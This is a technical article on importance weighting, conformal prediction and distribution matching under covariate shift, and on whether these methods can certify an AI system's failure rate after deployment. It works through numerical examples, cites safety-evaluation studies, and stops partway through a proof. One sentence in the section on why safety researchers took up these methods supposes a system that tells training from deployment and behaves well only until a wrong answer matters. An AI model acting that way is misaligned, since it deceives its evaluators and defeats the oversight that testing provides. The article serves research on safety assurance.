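# Importance weighting and distribution matching under covariate shift, and whether they can certify safety

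## Covariate shift and the idea of reweighting

Covariate shift occurs when a statistical model receives a different mix of inputs (covariates) in use than in training or testing, while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Importance weighting, a standard correction, counts each test case more or less heavily according to how common such cases will be in deployment. Distribution matching is a family of alternatives that change the inputs, the model's internal features or the choice of test cases until the training or test data match the deployment data. AI safety researchers care about these methods because they hope to test a system before release, correct for the difference between testing and deployment, and obtain an upper limit on how often the system will fail.

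This mismatch is common. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili et al., 2023) traces it to training data collected for generic use and to selection bias. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (Plaut) describes a well-known medical case in which neural networks trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from a single hospital did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on new ones from the first. The test at the first hospital had accurately measured performance there.

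In safety tests for language models, the mismatch is deliberate, since evaluators pick prompts that are hard, severe or adversarial. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, point out that such prompts are unrepresentative of what users send, and they measured how poorly the resulting scores track real use. One of OpenAI's regular evaluations consists of real user prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. The researchers looked at kinds of disallowed content whose rate in production rose or fell by a factor of 1.5 or more between releases. Comparing the models' scores on the evaluation prompts gave the right direction of change 54% of the time, little better than chance. The prompts are still good for finding failures, which is why evaluators collect them, but not for estimating how often failures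 occur in real use.

### The identity

The labelled training or test data come from the source distribution, P, and the inputs and outcomes that the system meets in deployment come from the target distribution, Q. Each distribution has two parts. The first is how common an input x is, written p(x) in the source and q(x) in the target. The second is how likely an outcome y is given x, written p(y|x) and q(y|x). If x is a scan, y might be whether the patient has pneumonia; if x is a prompt to a chatbot, y might be whether the reply does harm.

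Under covariate shift p(x) and q(x) differ while p(y|x) and q(y|x) are equal. Under conditional shift the second part changes too, as when the same-looking scan carries a different chance of pneumonia at a new hospital. (Label shift is the mirror image of covariate shift: the mix of outcomes changes, and the distribution of inputs given the outcome stays put.)

For a fixed model, let L(x, y) be the loss, which in the simplest case is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The target risk R(Q) is the average loss over the target distribution, so for a 0-or-1 loss it is the failure rate in deployment. The tester cannot observe this risk before release, but she can observe loss on the source. The density ratio, or importance weight, w(x) = q(x)/p(x), relates the source loss to the target risk. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) derives this relationship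 with integrals; with sums over all pairs of x and y, the derivation takes four lines.

1. R(Q) = Σ q(x) · q(y|x) · L(x, y). This is the definition of target risk.
2. R(Q) = Σ q(x) · p(y|x) · L(x, y). **This step uses covariate shift**, which allows p(y|x) to stand in for q(y|x).
3. R(Q) = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · p(y|x) · L(x, y). **This step uses overlap**, because it divides by p(x).
4. R(Q) = the average, under P, of w(x) · L(x, y).

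So the target risk equals the source average of the weighted loss, and a tester can estimate that average from source data.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, write the weight more generally as the ratio of the joint probabilities of input and outcome. That ratio factors into w(x) times q(y|x)/p(y|x). The tester would need outcomes from deployment to know the second factor, and she has none before release. Assuming covariate shift sets this factor to 1, so the weight depends only on the inputs.

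Overlap means that every kind of input that occurs in the target also occurs in the source, so that w is finite. Suppose that 5% of deployment inputs are of a kind the test set never contained. The weighted average leaves them out, because the test set has no examples of them to weight. The true failure rate may then be up to five percentage points higher than the estimate, and we could not detect this from the recorded failures.

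### A worked example

Suppose a system handles two kinds of input, routine and hard, and its failure rate on each kind is the same in the test and in deployment. Then the covariate shift assumption holds.

| Input | Share of source | Share of target | Weight | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 50% | 0.556 | 1% |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 5 | 8% |

In 10,000 tests the evaluator can expect about 90 failures on the 9,000 routine inputs and 80 on the 1,000 hard ones, for a source risk of 1.7%. With the weights, the 90 routine failures count as 50 and the 80 hard failures count as 400, which makes 450 in 10,000, or 4.5%. This matches the failure rate in deployment, which is half of 1% plus half of 8%. A million unweighted tests would estimate the 1.7% very precisely, but the deployed system would still fail at more than two and a half times that rate.

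The correction makes the estimate less precise, though. Eighty failures among the hard cases supply 400 of the 450, so a small chance change in their number moves the estimate a lot. This loss of precision is usually measured by the effective sample size, which is the number of samples from the target itself that would be as informative as n weighted source samples. It is roughly n divided by the mean of w² under P. Here the mean squared weight is 0.9 × 0.309 + 0.1 × 25, or 2.78, so 10,000 tests are equivalent to about 3,600. This rule of thumb uses only the weights and ignores where the failures fall. In this example failures are more common among the heavily weighted inputs, and an exact calculation of the variance gives an effective sample size of about 2,100.

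A certificate is a numerical upper bound on target risk that holds with a stated probability under stated assumptions, so the 4.5% estimate alone is not one. With a standard error of about 0.45 percentage points, the normal approximation gives a rough 95% upper limit of 5.2%. The statement "target risk is at most 5.2%, with 95% confidence, if covariate shift and overlap hold and the weights are right" has the form of a certificate. Most of the disagreement is about these three assumptions.

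*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of passes and failures. It recommends something close to this arithmetic, multiplying the failure rate in each category of harm by how often that category occurs in real use. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. In WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, such requests make up about 5 and 14 in every 10,000, respectively. Multiplying these frequencies by the failure rates gives roughly 1 and 7 unsafe replies per 100,000 queries, a much larger relative difference than between the failure rates alone.

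If the categories covered everything users ask and did not overlap, the sum of such products would be the target risk, by the same identity with categories in place of single inputs. But a benchmark's self-harm prompts, for example, may be far blunter or far more cunning than what users type on that subject, and a single weight for the whole category cannot correct for differences within it.

### Where the idea came from

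Survey statisticians were early users of reweighting. Some people are more likely than others to end up in a sample, so statisticians weight each answer by the inverse of the respondent's chance of selection. A person with a one-in-a-hundred chance represents a hundred people. The standard estimator of this kind comes from *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952).

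Importance sampling, which Kimura and Hino credit to Kahn and Harris (1951) among others, uses the same algebra for a different purpose. The analyst deliberately chooses the source distribution because the distribution of interest is awkward to sample from or the events that matter are rare in it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the technique to language models. Its method constructs an unsafe version of a model by steering its internal activations, then uses that version to estimate how often the original would produce harmful outputs too rare to find by brute-force sampling. The method weights outputs for a fixed set of prompts. The paper leaves modeling what ordinary users ask to future work, so the method does not currently correct for a difference in inputs.

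*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) is the usual starting point for the study of covariate shift as its own topic. It extends the survey problem to regression and shows that the density ratio is the best weight in large samples when the model is too simple to represent the truth.

### Training a model and grading one

Shimodaira weighted data to fit a model. The identity works equally well for evaluating a model that is already fitted, and treating these two uses as one causes much confusion.

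In training, the learner searches for the model with the lowest weighted loss, so different weights may lead to a different model. Whether that model is better depends on the model family, the amount of data and the training procedure. Biased weights can even be useful. Kimura and Hino note that fitting with the exact density ratio is numerically unstable, and that raising the ratio to a power between 0 and 1 makes fitting more stable but introduces some bias.

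In evaluation the model is fixed, and the weights change only the reported number. The identity then holds for any model, however its makers trained it, as long as they did not tune it on the same test cases. But an evaluator has less freedom than a learner to accept bias in exchange for stability. In the example above, the steadying trick with a power of one half changes the weights to 0.745 and 2.24, and the estimate drops to about 2.5% for a system that fails 4.5% of the time. Those weights might work well for training, but an evaluator who has to vouch for a failure rate can't use them unless she can also bound the bias.

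Model selection falls between training and evaluation. Cross-validation, which scores each candidate model on data held back from its training, is biased under covariate shift, but weighting the held-back losses by w(x) makes it almost unbiased. Certification depends on evaluation, so evidence about whether weighting helps a neural network learn does not settle whether weighted test results can support a bound.

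### Why safety researchers took it up

Ordinary generalisation theory assumes that training and deployment inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. Under that assumption, test performance carries over to deployment with an error that shrinks as the sample grows. LessWrong's *distributional shifts*, a reference entry on a forum for rationality and AI safety, warns that as deployment moves away from training, catastrophic behaviour that was very rare on the original inputs can become probable. Plaut argues that a developer who had seen something terrible in training would presumably not have released the system, so if it does something terrible afterwards, the likely cause is a difference between the two settings. He allows for exceptions, such as failures too rare to appear in testing. He also doubts that broader training can eliminate such differences, because situations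 keep arising that did not exist when training ended.

Importance weighting corrects for differences between distributions, so it is an obvious technique to try when deployment data differ from training data. It was the first technique that Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) considered in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early and influential research agenda, both for estimating performance in the new setting and for retraining. They imagined a developer with plenty of labelled data at training time and little or none from deployment. Statistical assurances about how often unnoticed failures will happen seemed to them critical to building safe systems.

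They objected that the variance of the estimate is "very large or even infinite" unless the two distributions are close together. In the routine/hard example, if hard inputs made up 0.1% of the tests instead of 10%, each would carry a weight of 500, and 10,000 tests would have an effective sample size of about 40. They also objected that the covariate shift assumption is very strong and cannot be tested without outcomes from deployment, so a system could fail silently. The LessWrong entry adds that a system able to tell training from deployment could behave well until a wrong answer matters, and that better learning guarantees would not obviously prevent this.

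Researchers hold four views on these difficulties. Some argue that labelled source data with sound weights can certify performance after deployment, provided that covariate shift and overlap hold. Others would transform the inputs or features until the source and target distributions match, so that what a model learned on one carries over to the other. A third group, including Williams and colleagues, prefers to start from deployment traffic, which leaves much less to correct. Sceptics reply that all these guarantees rest on assumptions the available data cannot check, and that a certificate is only as trustworthy as its assumptions.

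## The case that weighted data can certify performance after deployment

The argument for certification is strongest when the tester knows the weights exactly. If covariate shift and overlap also hold, certifying a deployed system reduces to the old statistical problem of bounding a mean from independent samples. The target risk is the mean of the weighted loss under the source distribution, and several classical inequalities limit how far a sample average can stray from its expected value. They hold at any sample size and for any model, because the tester uses only the record of which cases failed and needs no theory of how the system works inside.

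### Two bounds on a weighted failure rate

Hoeffding's inequality needs only the range of the weighted loss. Write R̂ for the weighted failure rate in the test, n for the number of tests, B for the largest weight and δ for the chance of error that the tester will accept. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(Q) ≤ R̂ + B · √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

In the routine/hard example, the largest weight was 5 and the weighted estimate was 4.5%. With 10,000 tests and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.0122. Multiplying it by the largest weight gives a margin of 6.1 percentage points, so the upper bound is 10.6%. This bound is valid, but it is more than twice the true rate.

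Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance V of the weighted loss:

R(Q) ≤ R̂ + √( 2V · ln(1/δ) / n ) + B · ln(1/δ) / 3n.

V is the mean of the squared weighted loss minus the square of the mean weighted loss. The mean of the squared weighted loss is 0.9 × 0.309 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 25 × 0.08, or 0.203, and the mean weighted loss is 4.5%, so V is 0.201. The square-root term is then 1.10 percentage points, the last term is 0.05 points, and the upper bound is 5.6%.

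The two results differ so much because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range, 0 to 5. Its bound must hold even for a quantity that is 0 half the time and 5 half the time, which has a variance of 6.25. The actual variance is about thirty times smaller, and Bernstein's inequality depends mainly on the variance. The largest weight appears only in its last term, which shrinks like 1/n and soon becomes negligible.

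A small change to the example shows how little the maximum weight may matter. Suppose a rare sort of hard input makes up 0.1% of the tests and 2% of deployment, so its weight is 20, and it has the same 8% failure rate as the other hard inputs. The true failure rate is still 4.5%, but Hoeffding's bound rises to 29%, while Bernstein's rises only from 5.6% to 5.8%. Unlike the maximum, the second moment of the weights (their mean square) depends on how rarely the heavy inputs occur.

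A tester does not know V in advance, so she has to estimate it from the same data. She would usually use an empirical Bernstein bound, which replaces V with the sample variance and enlarges the other terms to allow for error in that estimate. Here the bound is about 6.1%, a figure she could put in a report.

### Rényi divergence, and weights without a ceiling

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, replaced the unknown variance with a measure of how far the two distributions are apart. For a fixed model and any number a ≥ 1, their bound is

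R(Q) ≤ R̂ + 2B · ln(1/δ) / (3n) + √( 2 · [ d · R(Q)^(1−1/a) − R(Q)² ] · ln(1/δ) / n ).

Here d is the exponential of the Rényi divergence of order a + 1 between target and source, which equals the mean of w^(a+1) under P, raised to the power 1/a. With a = 1, d is the mean squared weight, 2.78 in the example. As a grows, d approaches the largest weight, 5, but the bound multiplies d by the target risk, which is small. The target risk appears on both sides of the inequality, so the tester solves for the largest value that satisfies it. She gets 8.7% with a = 1 and 5.9% in the limit of large a, without estimating any variance. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) contains the a = 1 version for label shift, where the weights depend on the outcome instead of the input.

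All of these formulas fail if the weights are unbounded, which happens even with ordinary distributions. Suppose inputs are normally distributed in both source and target, with a wider spread in the target. The ratio of target to source density then grows without limit in the tails. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) shows that, for source variance s² and target variance t², only moments of the weights below order t²/(t² − s²) are finite. The mean squared weight is therefore infinite once the target variance reaches twice the source variance (a standard deviation about 1.4 times as large), and the effective sample size is then zero at any n. The mean squared weight of any actual sample is still finite, so the problem may not show up in the data.

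If the weights have a finite second moment but no finite maximum, Chebyshev's inequality still gives a margin of √(V/(nδ)). Moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence widens that margin sevenfold, while the main term of Bernstein's bound widens by about half. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri used the same second-moment condition to prove learning guarantees that also cover a model chosen from a large family. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri later found the published proofs of the underlying inequalities incorrect or incomplete, and supplied full proofs for any moment of order above 1 in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (2013).

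### Weighted conformal prediction

So far the model has been fixed and the tester has measured how often it fails. She can instead choose a tolerable failure rate first, then make the system cautious enough to meet it. Conformal prediction does this by having the system return a set of all the answers it cannot rule out, rather than a single answer. A failure is a set that misses the true outcome. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues adapted the method to covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). With known weights and a tolerated miss rate α, it works as follows.

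1. Train the model, then choose a score for how badly an outcome y fits an input x, such as the distance between y and the model's prediction.
2. Compute the score on held-out labelled cases from the source. These are the calibration set.
3. Give each calibration case its weight w(x), give the new input its own weight, and divide by the total so that the shares sum to 1.
4. Treat the new input's share as if it sat at an infinitely bad score, since its true outcome is unknown.
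5. Find the smallest threshold such that the cases at or below it hold at least 1 − α of the total weight.
6. Return every outcome whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose a tester has 100 calibration cases, 90 routine and 10 hard, and every hard case has a worse score than any routine one. The tester wants 90% coverage, so the prediction sets should contain the true outcome nine times in ten. Ordinary conformal prediction counts the cases equally and puts the threshold at the tenth-worst score, which leaves nine of the ten hard cases outside. In deployment, where half the inputs are hard, the sets would contain the true outcome only about 55% of the time. With weighting, a new hard input and each hard calibration case hold 4.8% of the total weight apiece. The new input's weight counts toward the 10% that can be excluded, so only one calibration case can lie above the threshold,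 which rises to the second-worst score.

With 18 routine and 2 hard calibration cases, a new hard input would hold 20% of the weight, leaving 80% for the calibration cases. No finite threshold can then reach 90%, so the method returns the set of all possible outcomes, which is always correct but uninformative.

If we saw all 101 cases without knowing which was new, and they all came from one distribution, each would be equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, each case's chance of being the new one is proportional to its weight, because deployment produces heavily weighted inputs more often than testing does. So the chance that the new case is among the worst-scoring cases that together hold a share α of the weight is at most α. *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (Li, 2026) makes the coverage exactly 1 − α at every calibration size by using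 a random number to decide borderline outcomes. The proof doesn't require a good model, but a bad one produces large prediction sets.

### From an average guarantee to one for the set in hand

The 90% is a marginal guarantee, so it averages over everything random, including the draw of the calibration set. A developer, however, draws one calibration set and deploys one threshold. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, points out that even without shift, about half of all large calibration sets produce a threshold that misses too often. In a simulation with 1,000 calibration sets of 2,000 cases each and a tolerated miss rate of 5%, the actual rate exceeded 5% for 52.8% of the sets without shift, and for 50.1% under a mild shift with a largest weight of 2.3. The excess is usually small, since the miss rate has a standard deviation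 of around half a percentage point without shift, but a certificate that is wrong for about half of the developers who use it gives an individual developer little assurance.

A developer needs a statement such as "this threshold misses at most 5% of the time in deployment", from a procedure that is wrong for at most a fraction δ of calibration draws. Statisticians call this a training-conditional or PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. The basic method is to calibrate for a miss rate some margin below the limit. With no shift, 2,000 calibration cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 2.7 percentage points, so the developer calibrates for a 2.3% miss rate to certify 5%.

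A PAC guarantee still applies only to the average over inputs. A system that never fails on common inputs but always fails on some rare kind can satisfy it. Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025) note in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* that no method can in general guarantee coverage at every input.

### Rejection sampling

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Dobriban and colleagues, 2021) extends PAC guarantees to covariate shift. In its main method, the tester draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each of the n labelled source cases and keeps the case if the number is at most w(x)/B. The kept cases are independent draws from the target distribution, so the tester can count failures among them and apply the ordinary exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, without any weighted averages. On average, the tester keeps n/B cases.

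In the routine/hard example, she keeps all 1,000 hard tests and about one in nine of the 9,000 routine ones. That leaves 2,000 tests, half of them hard, with about 90 failures, which gives an exact 95% upper limit of about 5.3% on the target risk. A cruder alternative, also from Park and colleagues, skips the sampling and multiplies an upper bound on the source risk by B, because no failure has a weight above B. The table gives the 95% upper bounds for 10,000 tests, assuming the number of failures equals its expected value. The true target risk is 4.5% in both columns, and the second includes the rare inputs of weight 20.

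| Method | Largest weight 5 | Largest weight 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Source bound times largest weight | 9.6% | 38.6% |
| Hoeffding | 10.6% | 29.0% |
| Bernstein, variance estimated | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Bernstein, variance known | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| Rejection sampling, exact count | 5.3% | 6.3% |

Rejection sampling gives the lowest bound in the first column, even though it discards four in five tests. The discarded tests were routine and contributed little information about the target risk, and an exact bound based on a count is tighter than one from a general-purpose inequality. In the second column, only about 500 tests remain, and Bernstein's inequality with a known variance gives a tighter bound. Rejection sampling is awkward for a regulator because two analysts with the same data but different random numbers will certify different figures.

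### How tight a certificate can be

Pournaderi keeps every calibration case, runs the weighted threshold at a stricter level, and works out how much stricter it has to be. Suppose the tester aims for a miss rate of α, but her threshold misses more than α + γ of deployment cases. Then the threshold lies below the fixed point on the score scale that has a share α + γ of deployment cases above it. This can happen only if a certain weighted average over the calibration cases, whose expected value is at most −γ, comes out at zero or more. A single concentration inequality limits the probability of that. Earlier work by Pournaderi and Xiang needed an inequality covering all thresholds at once, which introduced an unknown constant, so the result described how the error shrinks but could not certify anything.

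The main part of the resulting margin is √( 2σ² · ln(1/δ) / m ) for m calibration cases, where

σ² = α² · (1 + χ²) + (1 − 2α) · α · T.

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the mean squared weight minus 1. T is the average weight over the fraction α of deployment with the largest weights. In Pournaderi's example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the training data and 1% of the test population, with a weight of about 21. A bound that scales with the maximum weight is as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller. But only 1% of deployment is affected, χ² is only 0.2, and T is 5.2. With a 5% limit, σ² is 0.24, compared with a worst case of 1.0 when the largest weight is 21. With 20,000 calibration cases and 95% confidence, the main term of the margin falls from 1.7 points to about 0.8.

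No cleverness can remove the cost of the shift entirely. Pournaderi proves that for any rule that sets a single threshold, and any given shift, there is some distribution of scores on which the miss rate is off by at least

0.18 · √( (1 + χ²) · α(1 − α) / m )

with probability at least one quarter, once m is large enough. Halving the error therefore takes four times the calibration data, and the required amount grows with χ². The upper and lower bounds agree in their dependence on m. They do not fully agree in their dependence on the shift, because the term with T has no counterpart in the lower bound, and Pournaderi leaves open whether another procedure could avoid it.

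At 95% confidence, to a first approximation, the weighted threshold needs a smaller margin than rejection sampling when T is less than about 0.45 times the largest weight. At 99.9% confidence, the cut-off rises to 0.69. In the routine/hard example, half of deployment has the largest weight, so T equals the largest weight and rejection sampling needs the smaller margin.

A tester may know the weight function without knowing χ² or T, since these depend on how common each weight is. Pournaderi's last construction estimates them from unlabelled source inputs, using part of δ for this, and still gives a finite-sample guarantee. It assumes that the weight function and an upper limit on it are known, and the largest weight in the sample cannot serve as that limit. It also needs enough data on rare groups. In the example, the method uses half of a 10,000-case sample for certification, and that half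 contains on average 2.5 members of the subgroup. When the margin reaches α, the method returns the set of all outcomes.

These requirements are demanding but not unreasonable. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence with a largest weight of 4, the Hoeffding version of the bound needs at least 9,600 calibration cases to give a usable set, and the Bernstein version needs at least 1,100.

### Tuning a system to a risk limit

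Safety limits often concern something other than coverage, such as the share of legitimate customers whom a fraud filter blocks. Almeida and colleagues extended the learn-then-test framework to such limits under covariate shift. The tester lists candidate settings of the system from most to least cautious. For each one, she uses weighted losses from the source to test the hypothesis that its target risk exceeds the limit α. She stops at the first setting where she cannot reject the hypothesis, and may use any earlier setting. The probability that any of these earlier settings exceeds the limit is at most δ.

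In their preferred test, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit and bets, case by case, that the weighted loss will average less than α. If the true average is above α, the gambler can expect to lose money, and the probability of ever reaching 1/δ units is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the tester can therefore reject the hypothesis that the true average is above α with 95% confidence once the gambler's capital reaches 20 units. The size of each bet adapts to the variance seen so far, so the test benefits from low variance much as Bernstein's inequality does.

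Almeida and colleagues tested the method on the Bank Account Fraud dataset. They randomly assigned transactions to three credit-risk groups, with probabilities that depended only on the client's credit score, so covariate shift held by construction. They then treated each group in turn as the target and the other two as the source. The goal was a false positive rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. Because that rate concerns only legitimate transactions, they gave every fraudulent transaction a loss of α, so that these transactions wouldn't affect whether the average loss exceeded α.

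Across 1,000 repeated subsamples, calibration without weights let the 95th percentile of the false positive rate reach about 10% in the high-risk group, twice the limit. It was needlessly strict for the other two groups, so it missed fraud it could have caught. Weighting and rejection sampling both kept to the limit except in the medium-risk group, where the rate exceeded it by about 0.25 percentage points, probably because the researchers estimated the weights instead of using the true ones. Direct weighting missed less fraud on average than rejection sampling in all three groups.

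They also ran an image classification task on DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches, clip art and other styles, with a limit of 10% on misses. The covariate shift assumption appears to fail on this task, and the methods met the limit for only two of the six target styles. For the other four, weighting brought the miss rate closer to 10% but not down to it. Almeida and colleagues observe that using the data more efficiently can make such violations worse, since a looser method has some slack that happens to absorb the error. The theory does not show this drawback of sharper bounds because it assumes its premises are true.

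*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) covers losses that can rise as well as fall as a system becomes more cautious. Like the original conformal guarantee, its guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. It requires a known weight function with a known maximum and a fallback setting whose target risk is below the limit by a sufficient margin. Even then, the expected risk may exceed the limit by an amount that grows in proportion to the largest weight. With 100 candidate settings and 10,000 calibration cases, the main part of that excess is 1.8 points without a shift and 8.9 points with a largest weight of 5. Reducing the 8.9 points to 1.8 would take 250,000 cases. The paper tests its unweighted method on synthetic and object-detection data, but its extension to shift is theoretical.

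### Where the weights are known by design

All of these results take the weights as given. This is sometimes reasonable, because someone chose the sampling probabilities and recorded them. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) contrasts studies whose designers control who gets selected with modern data collection by web crawler, where it is difficult or impossible to recover the probability that a given item was sampled.

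The simplest case is a stratified test set. If the evaluator chooses to make 10% of the tests hard, she knows that share exactly and needs only the share of hard inputs in deployment to compute the weights. Those weights are also right within the hard category if she draws the hard tests at random from the hard inputs that users send. If she writes the hard tests herself, the weights correct only each category's share of the total.

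Selective labelling is better still, because the company's own procedure can guarantee the assumptions of covariate shift. Suppose a company can have people grade only some of a large stream of inputs. It decides at random whether to grade each one, giving suspicious inputs a higher probability, and records the probability it used. Each graded input gets a weight of 1 divided by that probability. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) proves a deviation bound for such weighted averages, even when the probabilities depend on earlier results. Because the decision to grade depends on the input and never on its unseen outcome, the relation between input and outcome is the same in the graded sample as in the full stream. Overlap holds as long as every input has some chance of being graded.

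Logged decisions are another source of known weights. A recommender system or robot controller that chooses its actions partly at random can record the probability of each action it takes. In off-policy evaluation, which assesses a new policy without running it, the analyst weights each logged outcome by the new policy's probability of that action divided by the recorded one. Both probabilities come from known programs, so the weights don't have to be estimated. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows how to turn such logs into a lower bound on the new policy's performance that holds with a chosen probability.

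Certification is harder for long sequences of decisions because the weight of a sequence is the product of the ratios at each step. If the steps are alike and independent, the mean squared weight also multiplies across steps, so a value of 1.2 for one step becomes about 38 for twenty steps and 9,100 for fifty. A million logged sequences of fifty steps would then be about as informative as 110 sequences collected under the new policy. The certificate is therefore useful only if the new policy stays close to the old one or acts over short sequences. Off-policy weights also correct only for the change in the system's own choices. If the users change as well, the analyst needs a second weight for the inputs, which can't be computed from logs of the system's own probabilities.

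### The premises of the certificate

If the weights are known, the mathematics is sound and the bounds can be tight enough to use. A certificate such as "target risk is at most 5.6%, with 95% confidence" depends on the following premises.

1. Covariate shift holds.
2. Overlap holds.
3. The weights are correct, including the deployment shares that go into them.
4. The weights have a known maximum, or at least a finite second moment that the tester can bound.
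5. The test cases are independent draws from the source distribution, or come from a sampling scheme that the bound allows for.
6. The developer fixed the model and the definition of failure before using the test cases, or chose among settings by a method that accounts for the choice.
7. The graders recorded failures correctly.
8. The target distribution used for the weights is the one that the system will actually meet, for as long as the certificate is supposed to last.

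The tester can ensure that the fifth and sixth conditions hold by following a careful procedure, and she can audit the seventh. In selective labelling, her own procedure also ensures that most of the others hold, but only for the stream she sampled from. For a system not yet released, the first and eighth conditions are claims about a deployment that nobody has observed.

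## The case for transforming inputs or features until the distributions match

Weighting becomes useless when the shift is large. Suppose the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, N(0,1), in the source and N(5,1) in the target. The distributions overlap, since a normal density is never zero, but the mean squared weight is e²⁵, so a tester would need about 72 billion source samples to learn as much as she would from one target sample. Advocates of distribution matching try to remove the shift instead of correcting for it, by finding a transformation that gives source and target inputs the same distribution. After a perfect match, every weight is 1, and a model that works on the source should work equally well on the target.

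This reasoning is most convincing when the shift comes from the measuring equipment. Kouw and Loog note that medical scans differ between centres because scanners differ in vendor, calibration and acquisition protocol. If a new scanner adds 5 units to every reading, subtracting 5 restores the kind of reading the model was trained on. Weighting would be a mistake here even with unlimited data, because the covariate shift assumption fails when a reading of 6 on the new scanner means what a reading of 1 meant on the old one.

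### Maps applied to inputs

The simplest maps align means and covariances. With one feature, the developer subtracts the target mean, multiplies by the ratio of the source standard deviation to the target one, and adds the source mean. With several features, matrices do the same job:

z = m_P + C_P^(1/2) · C_Q^(−1/2) · (x − m_Q),

where m and C are the mean and covariance matrix of each distribution. The developer can compute this from unlabelled inputs alone, but the two distributions may still differ in every respect other than mean and covariance.

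Optimal transport matches the whole distribution. It moves the points of one distribution onto the other while keeping the average movement as small as possible, usually measured by squared distance. A developer can move the target inputs onto the source and keep the old classifier, or move the source inputs onto the target, keep their labels and train a new classifier on them. When movement is measured by plain distance, the smallest possible average is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions.

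Image translation uses a neural network to redraw images from one domain in the style of another, for instance to make simulated street scenes look like photographs. A second network is trained to distinguish the redrawn images from real ones, and the translator is trained until the second network can no longer do so. Some versions also train a translator in the opposite direction and penalise differences between the original image and the one produced by translating it to the other style and back.

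### Training features that hide the domain

Ganin and his co-authors moved the matching inside the model. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, built a network with three parts. A feature extractor turns each input into a list of numbers, a label predictor uses those numbers to predict the outcome, and a domain classifier uses them to predict whether the input came from the source or the target. The objective is

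E = (label loss on source) − c · (domain loss on source + domain loss on target),

where each loss is an average over the sample and c sets the strength of the matching. The feature extractor and label predictor minimise E, while the domain classifier maximises it by reducing its own loss. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of 128 inputs, half of them labelled source inputs and half unlabelled target inputs.
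2. Pass all of them through the feature extractor.
3. Compute the label loss on the source half and the domain loss on the whole batch.
4. Adjust the label predictor to reduce the label loss, and the domain classifier to reduce the domain loss.
5. Adjust the feature extractor to reduce the label loss and *increase* the domain loss.

For feature-extractor parameters θ and learning rate μ, the last step is

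θ ← θ − μ · ( ∂L_label/∂θ − c · ∂L_domain/∂θ ).

The minus sign inside the brackets is what makes the training adversarial. Ganin and colleagues implemented it with a "gradient reversal layer" between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. It leaves the features unchanged on the way forward and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so ordinary training software can do the rest. They raised c gradually from 0 towards 1, because the domain classifier's signal is noisy early in training. (A domain classifier can also help estimate density ratios, which is a separate use.)

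They compared this network with one trained only on source data and with one trained on target labels, which a developer adapting a model would not have. The table gives each network's accuracy on the target data. MNIST contains handwritten digits, MNIST-M blends the same digits with patches of colour photographs, SVHN contains photographed house numbers and GTSRB contains photographed traffic signs.

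| Source and target | Source only | Domain-adversarial | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| Synthetic numbers to SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| Synthetic signs to GTSRB | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

These are large gains, and weighting could not have produced the one on MNIST-M. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) points out that full-colour images never occur in MNIST, so the two datasets do not overlap. The method does not always help. From MNIST to SVHN, it did not improve on the unadapted model's accuracy of about 25%. On twelve pairs of product categories in Amazon reviews, where the task was to tell good ratings from bad ones, it raised average accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points over an ordinary network.

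### The bound behind the method

The theoretical support comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For every classifier h in a chosen family, they proved that

R(Q) ≤ R(P) + ½D + λ.

R(P) is the classifier's error on the source. D measures how much the source and target differ in ways this family of classifiers can detect. Any two classifiers in the family disagree at some rate on the source and at some rate on the target, and D is twice the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier in the family achieves.

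The proof mostly uses the triangle inequality. Call the best joint classifier h*.

1. On the target, h errs at most as often as h* errs plus as often as h and h* disagree.
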